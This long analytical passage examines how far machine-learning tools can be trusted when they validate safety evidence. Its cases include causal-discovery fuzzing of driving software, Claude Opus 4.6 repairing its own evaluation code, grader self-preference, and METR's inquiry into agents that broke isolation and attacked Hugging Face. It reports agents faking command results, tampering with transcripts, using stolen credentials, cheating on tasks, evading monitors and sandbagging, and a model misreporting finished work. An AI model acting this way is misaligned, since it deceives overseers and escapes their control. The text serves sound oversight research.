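In *CausalCompass*, Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran 11 methods more than 110,000 times, with eight kinds of departure from ideal data. Deep-learning methods did best in most scenarios, although their results varied more with the settings when the simulated relationships were linear. TCD-Arena, by contrast, ranks VARLiNGAM first for delayed effects. It did not include the four deep-learning methods in CausalCompass, and most of its simulated relationships were linear. Neither benchmark's main results come from driving data, so an engineer can't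 use them to decide which algorithm to use for a car.

Data preparation can also affect the results. Yi and colleagues found that NTS-NOTEARS performed poorly on raw data but well on *standardised* data, in which each variable is rescaled to have the same average and spread. When they used the true graph to set the threshold, standardising improved performance only on linear data, so part of its apparent effect depended on how the threshold was set.

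In a safety case, a specification curve should show how the result for the individual edge that the argument uses varies with the algorithm, significance level, lag limit and method of scaling the data.

### Reading p-values as support for a graph

Some engineers already use learned graphs to test automated cars. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built Causal-Fuzzer, which searches a driving simulator for situations where the driving software fails. They tested it on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

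After each simulated drive, Causal-Fuzzer learns a graph from 39 yes-or-no variables. Thirty-two record whether another vehicle is in a given area around the car, five describe the car's action, and two record who caused a collision. The tool then alters the vehicles with the largest estimated effects and looks for drives whose graphs contain new combinations of edges. It found an average of 98.4 violations per 10-hour run, compared with 42.4 for the best competing tool.

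To check the graphs, the researchers learned a graph from each of 200 drives and ran several statistical tests. They took p-values below 0.05 as evidence that the graphs were accurate. Whether that is right depends on each test's *null hypothesis*, the claim a small p-value counts against. The paper does not state the null hypotheses, so the table gives them in their usual form.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Mean p-value |
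|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The graph fits no better than copies with the variable names shuffled | 0.001 |
| Conditional independence | Two variables are independent once certain others are fixed | 0.001 |
| Add a random common cause | The estimated effect stays the same | 0.918 |
| Drop a random part of the data | The estimated effect stays the same | 0.869 |

In the permutation test, a small p-value means that the graph fits better than nearly all the shuffled copies. This is weak evidence that the graph is correct, because a graph with many wrong arrows can still fit better than random ones.

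The conditional independence test is usually read the opposite way. A missing edge in a causal graph implies that two variables are independent once the right other variables are held fixed, so if a test of that independence gives a p-value of 0.001, the data contradict the graph. A small p-value would support the graph only if Tang and colleagues had tested pairs that the graph connects, and even then it would be evidence of a link, not of its direction. The paper doesn't specify which pairs they tested. They say the test was meant to check whether the graph and the data had the same independences, in which case a mean p-value of 0.001 would be a bad result.

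The researchers interpreted the last two tests in the opposite way, correctly treating a small p-value as a warning. Both tests gave large p-values, which means that the estimated effects were stable. But adding an unrelated random variable shouldn't change an estimate even if the graph's arrows are wrong, and a wrong graph could easily pass both tests.

The paper also reports a mean squared error of 0.112 for the graph's predictions but gives no baseline. For a yes-or-no event that happens 13% of the time, always predicting 0.13 gives an error of 0.113. The paper does not mention holding back any data for testing, so the graphs may have been tested on the same records they were learned from, which tends to lower the error.

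The algorithm also may not have suited the data. Causal-Fuzzer uses LiNGAM, which assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus continuous random noise, and yes-or-no variables don't fit that assumption. LiNGAM also treats the snapshots as independent samples, although a car's surroundings usually change little from one moment to the next. On simulated data with this kind of dependence over time, Montagna and colleagues found that the methods they plotted did about as well as a random baseline. LiNGAM was not among those methods, but it also assumes independent samples.

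The 98.4 violations stand even if the learned graphs are poor, because the simulator determines whether the car collided or failed to reach its destination. A poor graph could at worst make the search less efficient. Errors in the graphs do affect the claim that Causal-Fuzzer tests more thoroughly. Tang and colleagues measure thoroughness by counting distinct combinations of edges in the learned graphs, and Causal-Fuzzer averaged 183.3 against 150.1 for the best competitor. If many of those edges are wrong, the higher count may not mean that the tool explored more of the car's behaviour. A developer could reasonably cite the violations as failures found, but should be more cautious about citing the count of edge combinations as evidence that few failures remain.

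### An audit with a known answer

Another way to validate a causal tool is to build a test with a known answer. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for an audit of *end-to-end planners*, neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a driving path. These planners learn by imitating human drivers and can learn to respond to irrelevant cues. For example, a planner might slow near a certain building because drivers in the training data often slowed there.

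The audit intervenes directly on the planning software and doesn't learn a causal graph. It removes one perceived object at a time from the planner's input and measures how far the planned path moves. It also calculates from the object's position, speed and type whether the object could physically affect the drive. If removing an object that couldn't affect the drive moves the path a lot, the audit flags it.

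On a synthetic benchmark in which the researchers set the status of every object, the audit achieved an F1 score of 0.92, while the next-best method that needs no retraining scored 0.50. An F1 score is much more informative than a p-value here because it is based on actual mistakes. The result still depends on the physics-score cut-offs that determine which objects the audit may flag, and on how closely the synthetic scenes resemble real ones.

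Guo and colleagues also ran the audit on SparseDrive, an existing planner, using recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset. On average, relevant road users influenced the path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. In some frames, though, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the path as much as a relevant one did. Nobody had independently labelled the objects in these recordings, so the physics score determined which were irrelevant. The score's inputs come from the planner's own perception module, which is also a trained model. If that module wrongly places a van outside the car's lane, the audit could flag the planner's sensible caution as an error.

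The researchers found another circular check in their own design. To test whether the planner became more stable once they had removed the flagged objects, they would delete objects with low physics scores and see whether the path changed. But a repair that had already removed every such object would pass automatically, because none were left to delete. It scored a perfect 1.00 on every planner they tried, whether or not the audit was right. They replaced this test with two that choose objects without using the physics score.

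### Experts and real interventions

Real data seldom come with a true graph, because establishing one means showing what happens when each cause changes while the others stay fixed. Biologists can do this with cells. One of the most popular real datasets in the field, which Machlanski and colleagues also used, records 11 proteins and related molecules, and experts accept a graph of 17 edges between them. On a public road, nobody can vary the rain while holding traffic density fixed. A software update to the car's detector can also change the effects of darkness or rain, so even a correct graph may soon be out of date.

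Experts can supply part of what is missing by ruling out arrows from missed pedestrians to darkness, putting causes before effects in time, and naming common causes that the records leave out. They know less about what happens inside a neural network. An engineer can explain why low light makes an image noisy, but may not know that a detector relies on the outline of a pedestrian's legs and fails when someone wears a long coat. Yi and colleagues advise that in high-stakes uses, experts should validate a learned graph and analysts should check it across methods, settings and ways of preparing the data. Even after these checks, algorithms that share an assumption can make the same mistake.

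An intervention can settle a disputed edge without any graph. To test whether darkness makes the car miss pedestrians, a company could put the same dummies in the same places on a test track and randomly assign each run to day or night. If the true miss rates were 3% and 4.9%, it would need about 3,100 encounters in each condition for a 90% chance of a p-value below 0.01. That many encounters would take a lot of work on a track but very little in a simulator, where the company can change the lighting and leave everything else the same. However, the simulated result would apply only to rendered darkness, so the company would still have to check some of the scenes on a real road at night.

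## Claude Opus 4.6 and the repair of its own test software

In most of the cases so far, the learned tool and the evaluated system were different models. Claude Opus 4.6, however, worked on the software that was testing it. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's *System Card* (2026), the capabilities and safety report released with it in February 2026. Staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the company's coding agent Claude Code, to debug the evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure.

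Anthropic acknowledges that a model with bad goals could use such work to influence the tests, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It thinks the risk was small in this case because models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. A model with such goals would pursue them across many different situations, hide them, and be willing to cause a catastrophe to achieve them.

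Both reasons concern deliberate interference, but tests can also give distorted results without any hidden goal. A model can introduce an ordinary bug into its own tests, or a grader from the same model family can score it too leniently.

### Ordinary bugs

Broken test software can easily make a model look safer than it is. If a tool crashes during a test of hacking skill, the model fails the task and seems less dangerous. If a scenario meant to tempt the model doesn't load properly, the model has no chance to misbehave. Bugs can also make a model look worse than it is. In Gringras's study, missing answer options made models look more biased.

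Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 mentions mistakes that matter for this kind of work, including errors in date arithmetic, ignored tools and accidentally deleted files. It also notes that the model sometimes falsified the results of failed tools in difficult tasks. The careless errors are a reason for concern for a team that relied on the same model to repair its tests, though Anthropic finds them mildly reassuring because a model that makes them would struggle to hide a secret goal over many tests.

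People at Anthropic must review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, but these contain only some of its research code, so a quick fix to a test script could go unreviewed.

At least one of the tests, SHADE-Arena, had problems. It measures whether a model can secretly complete a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic privately said its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological issues and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the test than reported. METR found this slightly reassuring about the model but became slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in the other experiments. METR does not connect the problems with Opus 4.6's repairs.

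### A grader's preference for its own family

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to score its automated behavioral audit of Opus 4.6. This raises a concern about *self-preference*, a model's tendency to overrate its own output or that of a closely related model. A strong model may rate its own answers higher because they are better, which makes self-preference hard to measure.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two explanations:

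1. Twenty models answered the same 100 everyday questions.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers to a question counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points.
3. Each model compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.
4. Each model also compared pairs of equally good answers that other models had written, which gave a baseline.

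The self-preference score is the share of comparisons in which a model consistently chose its own answer, minus the share in which it consistently chose a designated answer from the baseline pairs. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no significant preference.

| Model | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
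| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Being good at judging did not stop a model from favouring its own answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the best of the twenty models at recognising clearly superior answers, and it also had the strongest preference for its own.

Subtracting the baseline does not cancel a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline, as they define it, counts every pair of outside answers in both directions, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent, whatever the judge's tastes are. A model that writes and prefers long answers would still appear to favour itself. Even a bias that comes only from shared tastes is a concern for safety grading, because a grader that shares the evaluated system's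 idea of good behaviour may overlook that system's faults without recognising whose they are.

The standard of equal quality is also questionable. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin that defined a tie. If both models overrate Claude's style, Sonnet 4.5 may only seem to underrate its own answers because it disagrees with their scores. Human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

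Anthropic's own test was closer to safety grading. Anthropic asked Claude models to rate the safety of AI agents' behaviour from 0 to 10, using transcripts in which some agents misled users or gave themselves extra permissions. It told the graders either that Claude had produced a transcript or that another company's model had, although all the transcripts came from a model that was not among the graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were measurably more lenient when told that the agent was Claude. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more lenient by less than 0.2 points.

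Sonnet 4.5 therefore favoured Claude in one study and marked itself down in the other. The results are compatible, because Anthropic varied only the label on a transcript, while Yang and colleagues gave the models their own text without labels. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the grader read unlabelled transcripts from a closely related model, which neither study tested. Anthropic notes that its test can't show whether a grader recognises its own work, and Yang and colleagues did not separate self-preference from preference for a model family.

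A constant leniency towards Claude would largely cancel out when Anthropic compares one Claude model with another. But it would still affect comparisons with other companies' models, such as Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6's rate of misaligned behaviour is comparable to that of the best-aligned frontier models.

Changing the prompt can reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, though most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose score fell by 69.9%. The other three models' scores fell by less than 20% on average. Adding a grader from another company seems a more direct remedy, although it may still miss some of the same problems.

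### Deliberate interference

Anthropic tested whether its models would secretly weaken a classifier they were asked to write for internal use, in a scenario which implied that every flag would cost the company money. Opus 4.6 never did, while the older Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time, in one case by "setting an impossibly high bar" for a flag. Anthropic calls the scenario somewhat leading and contrived, so a model might recognise it as a test. The company also reran 9,000 past requests from its own staff with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage.

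Unlike these tests, which concern what the model is inclined to do, SHADE-Arena measures what it can do when told to. Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed in 18% of attempts when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic argues that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. That is reasonable for a plan with many steps, since three independent attempts would all succeed only about 0.6% of the time. But tampering with a test might take only one altered line of code, and an 18% chance of success on a single attempt is not small.

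### How far the reassurance is circular

Anthropic cites its tests, which found no dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, as a reason not to worry about the software that ran them. This reasoning is partly circular, because if Opus 4.6 had such goals, it might have changed the software to hide them.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how likely the tampering was to work. Let $p$ be the probability, before any tests, that a model trained this way has dangerous goals. Let $d$ be the probability that sound tests would expose those goals, and $t$ the probability that a model with such goals would rig the tests unnoticed. If a model without such goals always passes, then the probability of dangerous goals after a clean result is

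$$P(\text{dangerous goals} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{p\,\big(1-d(1-t)\big)}{p\,\big(1-d(1-t)\big) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that $p$ is 2% and $d$ is 90%. If tampering is impossible, a clean result lowers the probability from 2% to 0.2%. If tampering would work half the time, the probability falls only to 1.1%, and if it would always work, the probability stays at 2%. Clean results are therefore still worth something when the model has worked on the tests, but how much they are worth depends on $t$, which has to be estimated from other evidence. (A later section deals more formally with evidence that is not independent.)

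It also matters which software Opus 4.6 repaired. The disclosure does not name the tests, and it describes the infrastructure at risk as designed to measure the model's *capabilities*. The problem extends to the search for bad goals if the repairs affected the behavioral audit, but not if they affected only tests of coding or biology.

Anthropic and METR rely on several grounds for thinking that Opus 4.6 is safe, and these depend on the repaired software to different degrees.

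| Ground | Could the repairs have affected it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests found no dangerous goals | Yes, if they touched those tests | A model with such goals might have hidden them |
| Expectations from training | Not directly | Part of the evidence comes from Opus 4.5 |
| Limited ability to hide goals | The test scores, yes; a staff survey, no | The tests may understate the model's ability |
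| Outside testing and review | Outsiders' own tests, no; their reading of Anthropic's results, yes | Outsiders see only part of the evidence |
| Public use without major incident | No | It came after the decision to release the model |

The expectations from training matter most because they are the best evidence about $p$. Anthropic gives three arguments for them. First, Opus 4.5, a similar model, had been widely used without signs of dangerous goals. Second, researchers who deliberately tried to create misaligned models found it hard to produce coherent or subtle misalignment through small changes to the normal training process. Third, the training tasks were too narrow to reward a model for seeking power.

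None of these arguments depends on the tests of Opus 4.6, but even the one that looks most independent, about narrow tasks, relies partly on evidence from Opus 4.5, a model from the same family. Anthropic had no precise definition of a narrow task, so it gave Opus 4.5 the code for each *training environment*, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and asked how likely the environment was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to change the wider world. On a scale from 0 to 100, no environment that Opus 4.5 managed to scan scored above 18.

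Anthropic bases its trust in Claude graders mainly on dozens of hours of human review, so these checks also ultimately depend on people. Researchers chose a substantial minority of the reviewed transcripts at random, by text search, or by other methods that ignored the graders' scores, which is the right way to look for false negatives. They found few important ones, but they read only a handful of SHADE-Arena transcripts.

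Reading transcripts checks the grader but only weakly checks the software around it. A reviewer can't tell from the transcripts that the software skipped a scenario or later left a transcript's score out of the average. To check the repairs more directly, Anthropic could run the same saved transcripts through the old and new versions of the code and have a person explain every score that changed.

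### METR's review

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Its review does not discuss the repairs to the test software, but it examines most of the grounds for Anthropic's reassurance.

METR accepted that Anthropic's alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was "uncertain" about the further claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR doubted that the assessment was sensitive enough, because models could recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests and behave differently in them.

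METR also pointed to misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring the length of software tasks that Opus 4.6 could handle, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the infrastructure and the method of detecting cheating differed. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating is much less serious than a plan to cause a catastrophe, but if the assessment missed one kind of misbehaviour, it may have missed others.

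A second major objection concerned the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. This evidence comes from people, so a bug in the test software couldn't have produced it directly. But METR noted that five of the 16 had originally answered that such a replacement was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up, which METR thought might have put pressure on them.

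METR had fewer concerns about Opus 4.5's scan of the training environments, although it made three comments on it:

- The prompt should ask more explicitly what each environment's scoring rule rewards. An environment can have harmless instructions and still give points for harmful behaviour.
- The scan failed to run on 4% of the environments, a figure that Anthropic gave METR privately. This could matter a great deal if the worst environments were also the ones that broke the scan.
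- People at Anthropic did a basic review of the unscanned environments and found that they did not seem more worrying than the rest, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

METR therefore downgraded the issue from significant to minor. It still recommended using several different models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying the results, in case a single model missed something or colluded with the system under review. It also recommended *red-teaming* the scan, or deliberately trying to defeat it. This would help interpret the top score of 18, which is hard to interpret without knowing what score Opus 4.5 would give an environment that does reward power-seeking.

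METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. No bug or bias in Anthropic's tests could have created that record. But Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model, and a few weeks without major incidents are weak evidence about behaviour that is rare or that a model hides until the stakes are high. Anthropic concedes that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing noticeable for many months, although it considers this very unlikely for current models.

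The review was only partly independent. METR had the unredacted report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, but much of METR's work was assessing Anthropic's results rather than repeating the tests. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but did not. The only redaction was to one minor point, which METR reworded to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 was trained. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. After Anthropic revised its risk report in March, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, but kept its doubts about the assessment's sensitivity.

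### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Opus 4.6 had helped to repair its own tests, and by June 2026 it had also helped to screen a successor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from that model's training and looked for worrying behaviour. If the tests of Opus 4.6 missed a flaw that affects its judgment, that flaw could affect the evidence about later models.

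Ordinary errors were still common enough to matter. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the new model, Anthropic found 41 cases of the model stating an unverified guess as fact and 16 of it reporting work as finished or verified when it was not. Claude identified these cases, so the counts are learned evidence too. In a separate case, an engineer asked the model to translate prompts for safety evaluations into six languages. The model said that night's run had verified its code, although the code had changed since then, and the engineer had to press it to test the final version.

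Anthropic also discovered a bug that had affected every past run of one capability test. The test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, but the software did not specify which type of processor to use, and the processor affects the training time. Anthropic does not attribute the bug to Claude, but it went undetected through several generations of models and could be found without suspecting that anyone had tampered with the test.

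Anthropic found very little self-preference in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, saw it in Opus 4.7, and then found no significant sign of it in Mythos 5. Because self-preference has not declined steadily as the models improved, a developer needs to repeat the test for each new grader.

As an experiment, Anthropic also had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, review a draft of the alignment assessment. The reviewer could read many of the company's internal discussions, and Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented them or left out important concerns. It judged the draft fair. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable but slightly more favorable than the reviewer's own list of concerns seemed to justify. The reviewer also described the assessment as being about "my alignment properties", although the assessment was of a different model. Such a review can catch a concern that staff discussed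 and then omitted, but it is unlikely to catch a software error that nobody had noticed.

Outside tests sometimes produced different results from Anthropic's own. In Anthropic's SHADE-Arena tests, when the monitor could not see the models' reasoning, Mythos 5 completed 14.4% of the harmful side tasks unnoticed and Mythos Preview 15.5%. On a second internal test, Mythos 5 was less stealthy than Mythos Preview. But in its own ControlArena tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5 was better than Mythos Preview at completing harmful side tasks undetected. The tasks and monitors differed, so both results could be right, but Anthropic's tests alone would have suggested that Mythos 5 was no better than Mythos Preview at evading detection.

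## AI agents as investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Outside investigators can depend on machine learning tools as heavily as developers do. In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work.

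Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. They published the results in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading.

### Records too long to read

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the average were two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and 65 working years to read them all. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Most were pieces of files that the agents had split up to send.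 The investigators sorted the entries into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

The analysis used roughly $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI provided free, and METR took no payment. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. METR considers a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the time available, so the realistic alternative was for people to read a small sample.

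### From sweeps to conclusions

Much of the analysis followed the same three steps:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol went through all the transcripts in pieces, looking for one kind of behaviour. It listed the most relevant entries in each piece, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent, also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It sometimes had further agents read whole transcripts. It then wrote a report on how common the behaviour was, with the best examples.
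3. The investigators read these reports and opened some of the excerpts themselves.

METR calls the first step a sweep, and it ran twelve of them over the full set of transcripts. One looked for agents that joined the attack, and others looked for agents that deceived people, deleted messages, tampered with their own transcripts or tried to warn a human. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the sweeps.

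The investigators read many of the board's messages and parts of many transcripts by hand. Analysis agents had selected most of those parts, but the investigators also read some chosen at random and some that OpenAI's researchers pointed out. Checking the agents' selections is a good way to catch false findings, but it rarely reveals what the agents left out.

### Errors in the analysis

METR caught several mistakes by the analysis agents, some of them late. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for interesting behaviour produced many claims that did not hold up when checked. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real.

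GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the investigated agent's view of events. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

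METR expects that other errors remain, and it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. For example, analysis agents classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and reported that 97 were seeking access to the scoring system or information about it. The investigators did not have time to inspect those classifications in detail. METR also warns that the summaries may make the attacking agents' reasoning look more innocent, and their teamwork more impressive, than they were.

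Some figures depended heavily on the definition used. One classifier labeled at least 20% of the agents as clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

### OpenAI's model reading OpenAI's agents

GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts, was closely related to the agents that produced them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. In the largest batch, 122 of the 1,196 transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a tenth of the transcripts it read there were its own output.

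METR says it was "not robust" to the possibility that its analysis agents were deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked on the analysis, had taken part in activity that it recognised as outside its task, and METR worried that reading about agents working together might encourage the model to side with them. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

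The charitable summaries might reflect a bias toward related models, but GPT-5.6 Sol may accept the reasoning of any agent too readily. Having an unrelated model reread some of the transcripts would help distinguish between these explanations, and METR itself had recommended using several models for important reviews when it assessed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. OpenAI probably wouldn't have allowed raw transcripts to be sent to a competitor's model, since it redacted even short excerpts of its models' reasoning. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that problem.

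### Quotations, counts and claims of absence

Unreliable readers can still produce reliable findings if people can check the findings without repeating the search. METR's results differ a great deal in this respect:

| Finding | What a sceptic would have to do |
|---|---|
| A command that should print "REAL" shows the output "SPOOFTEST" | Open the transcript |
| At least 96 transcripts contain faked command results | Open all 96 (missed cases would only raise the number) |
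| About 700 agents joined the attack | Estimate how many the sweep missed and how many it wrongly included |
| No agent tried to warn a human | Show that the sweep missed no such attempt |

A quotation is the easiest kind of evidence to check, because a person can locate it in the log within minutes, whichever model found it. But an accurate quotation can still mislead if the analysis agent chose an unusual one or explained it badly, as with the malicious code change.

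Even the log of this incident was open to doubt, because in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent made the record show something other than what its command had done. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests.

A claim that something did not happen can be wrong because the records are incomplete or because the search missed something in them. METR tested well for incomplete records. It drew 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the action that wrote each one. Using the roughly 285 transcripts that OpenAI had first supplied, the agent traced only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to their authors. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six, and a larger check suggested that the transcripts covered about 30% of the attack messages. OpenAI then provided many more transcripts. When METR repeated the test with a new sample,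 the agent found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more.

The test is convincing even though a fallible model did the searching. A person can check each match at its source, and a failed search makes the records look less complete than they are, so the most likely error is an underestimate. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. The test found 99 matches out of 100, so this is a reasonable best guess, though the 95% confidence interval starts just below 95%. The transcripts also have gaps, and METR estimates that they cover a bit over 90% of activity on the board.

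The second possibility is harder to rule out. An early sweep for deception missed the faked command results, which METR discovered only in follow-up work on its third visit. METR then ran a sweep specifically for tampering, which still missed several cases the investigators already knew about. METR thinks it missed them mostly because the faking was complex and happened in background processes that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to follow.

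METR thinks the agents probably hadn't hidden anything more serious, partly because of its sweeps. It also argues that tampering that erases its own traces is far more sophisticated than the crude tests it found, so agents that had managed it should have left some intermediate attempts behind. This argument is stronger than a clean search alone because it only requires the sweeps to be able to find moderately well-hidden cases. It would be stronger still if the investigators had thoroughly searched the message board for announcements of success, which they say they did not do.

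### Hall and Thompson's test of AI auditors

METR could not say what share of misbehaviour GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, because nobody had the correct answers for 1,300 transcripts. Partly in response to METR's warnings, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on logs that people had already labelled.

The logs came from METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of transcripts from AI agents attempting METR's benchmark tasks. METR built it because it had started using language models to monitor its own evaluations and had no reference labels to check the models' judgments against. The auditors had to identify *reward hacking* (cheating to get a better score) and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly to hide an ability). The collection also includes runs that reviewers confirmed to be harmless.

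Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with the two models METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. All the auditors flagged a log in which OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass, but they missed some subtler cases. OpenTools' news summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, puts GPT-5's catch rate for reward hacking at 98% and reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

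When misbehaviour is rare, a 5% false-positive rate makes most flags wrong, as in the opening example of 10,000 transcripts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of them. If 2% of sessions were bad, an auditor that caught 98% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 6.9% of all sessions, and only 29% of its flags would be correct.

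Zhang dealt with false alarms by having GPT-5.6 Sol sceptically review every case flagged as severe. This is sensible for a study of how often agents misbehave, but the review doesn't include sessions that the first pass overlooked, so it can't reduce the misses.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Those estimates still require someone to correct the raw count, which is more than three times too high in the example above.

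The study is a good test of yes-or-no verdicts on single logs, but METR's analysis agents also chose examples, explained motives and wrote long reports. Several of the errors that METR caught came from these other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the auditors in the study. Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to label the logs. A different prompt might have avoided the refusals, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

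The study also leaves open whether a model is more lenient towards agents from its own company, which Hall and Thompson are beginning to investigate. The sandbagging examples were mostly artificial. Researchers typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing that instruction from its written reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave fewer clues.

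### Planted test items

Investigators can estimate how often their search misses relevant passages by planting some themselves. Suppose they want to claim that no agent tried to warn a human. They write 40 short passages in which an agent does try, insert each into a different randomly chosen transcript, and run their usual search. The search finds 36, so the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 24%.

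If the sweep also finds 27 real attempts, the investigators can estimate that there were 27 / 0.9 = 30 and that it missed about three. If it finds no real attempts, they can ask how likely that result would be if some existed. With a miss rate of $m$ and $k$ real cases, and assuming that the sweep misses each one independently,

$$P(\text{nothing found}) = m^k$$

| Miss rate | 1 real case | 2 real cases | 3 real cases | 5 real cases |
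|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 24% | 24% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |

At a miss rate of 10%, an empty result is good evidence against two or more warnings, but the sweep could easily have missed one. The last row assumes that real warnings are much subtler than the planted ones. The investigators would still believe the miss rate was 10%, but if it was actually 80%, the sweep would have a one-in-three chance of missing all of five real warnings.

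One of METR's own tests has this weakness, although it concerned times instead of misbehaviour. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. But known times are usually close together, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate. The worst prediction was about nine hours off, and METR warns that errors of hours are possible where known times are sparse.

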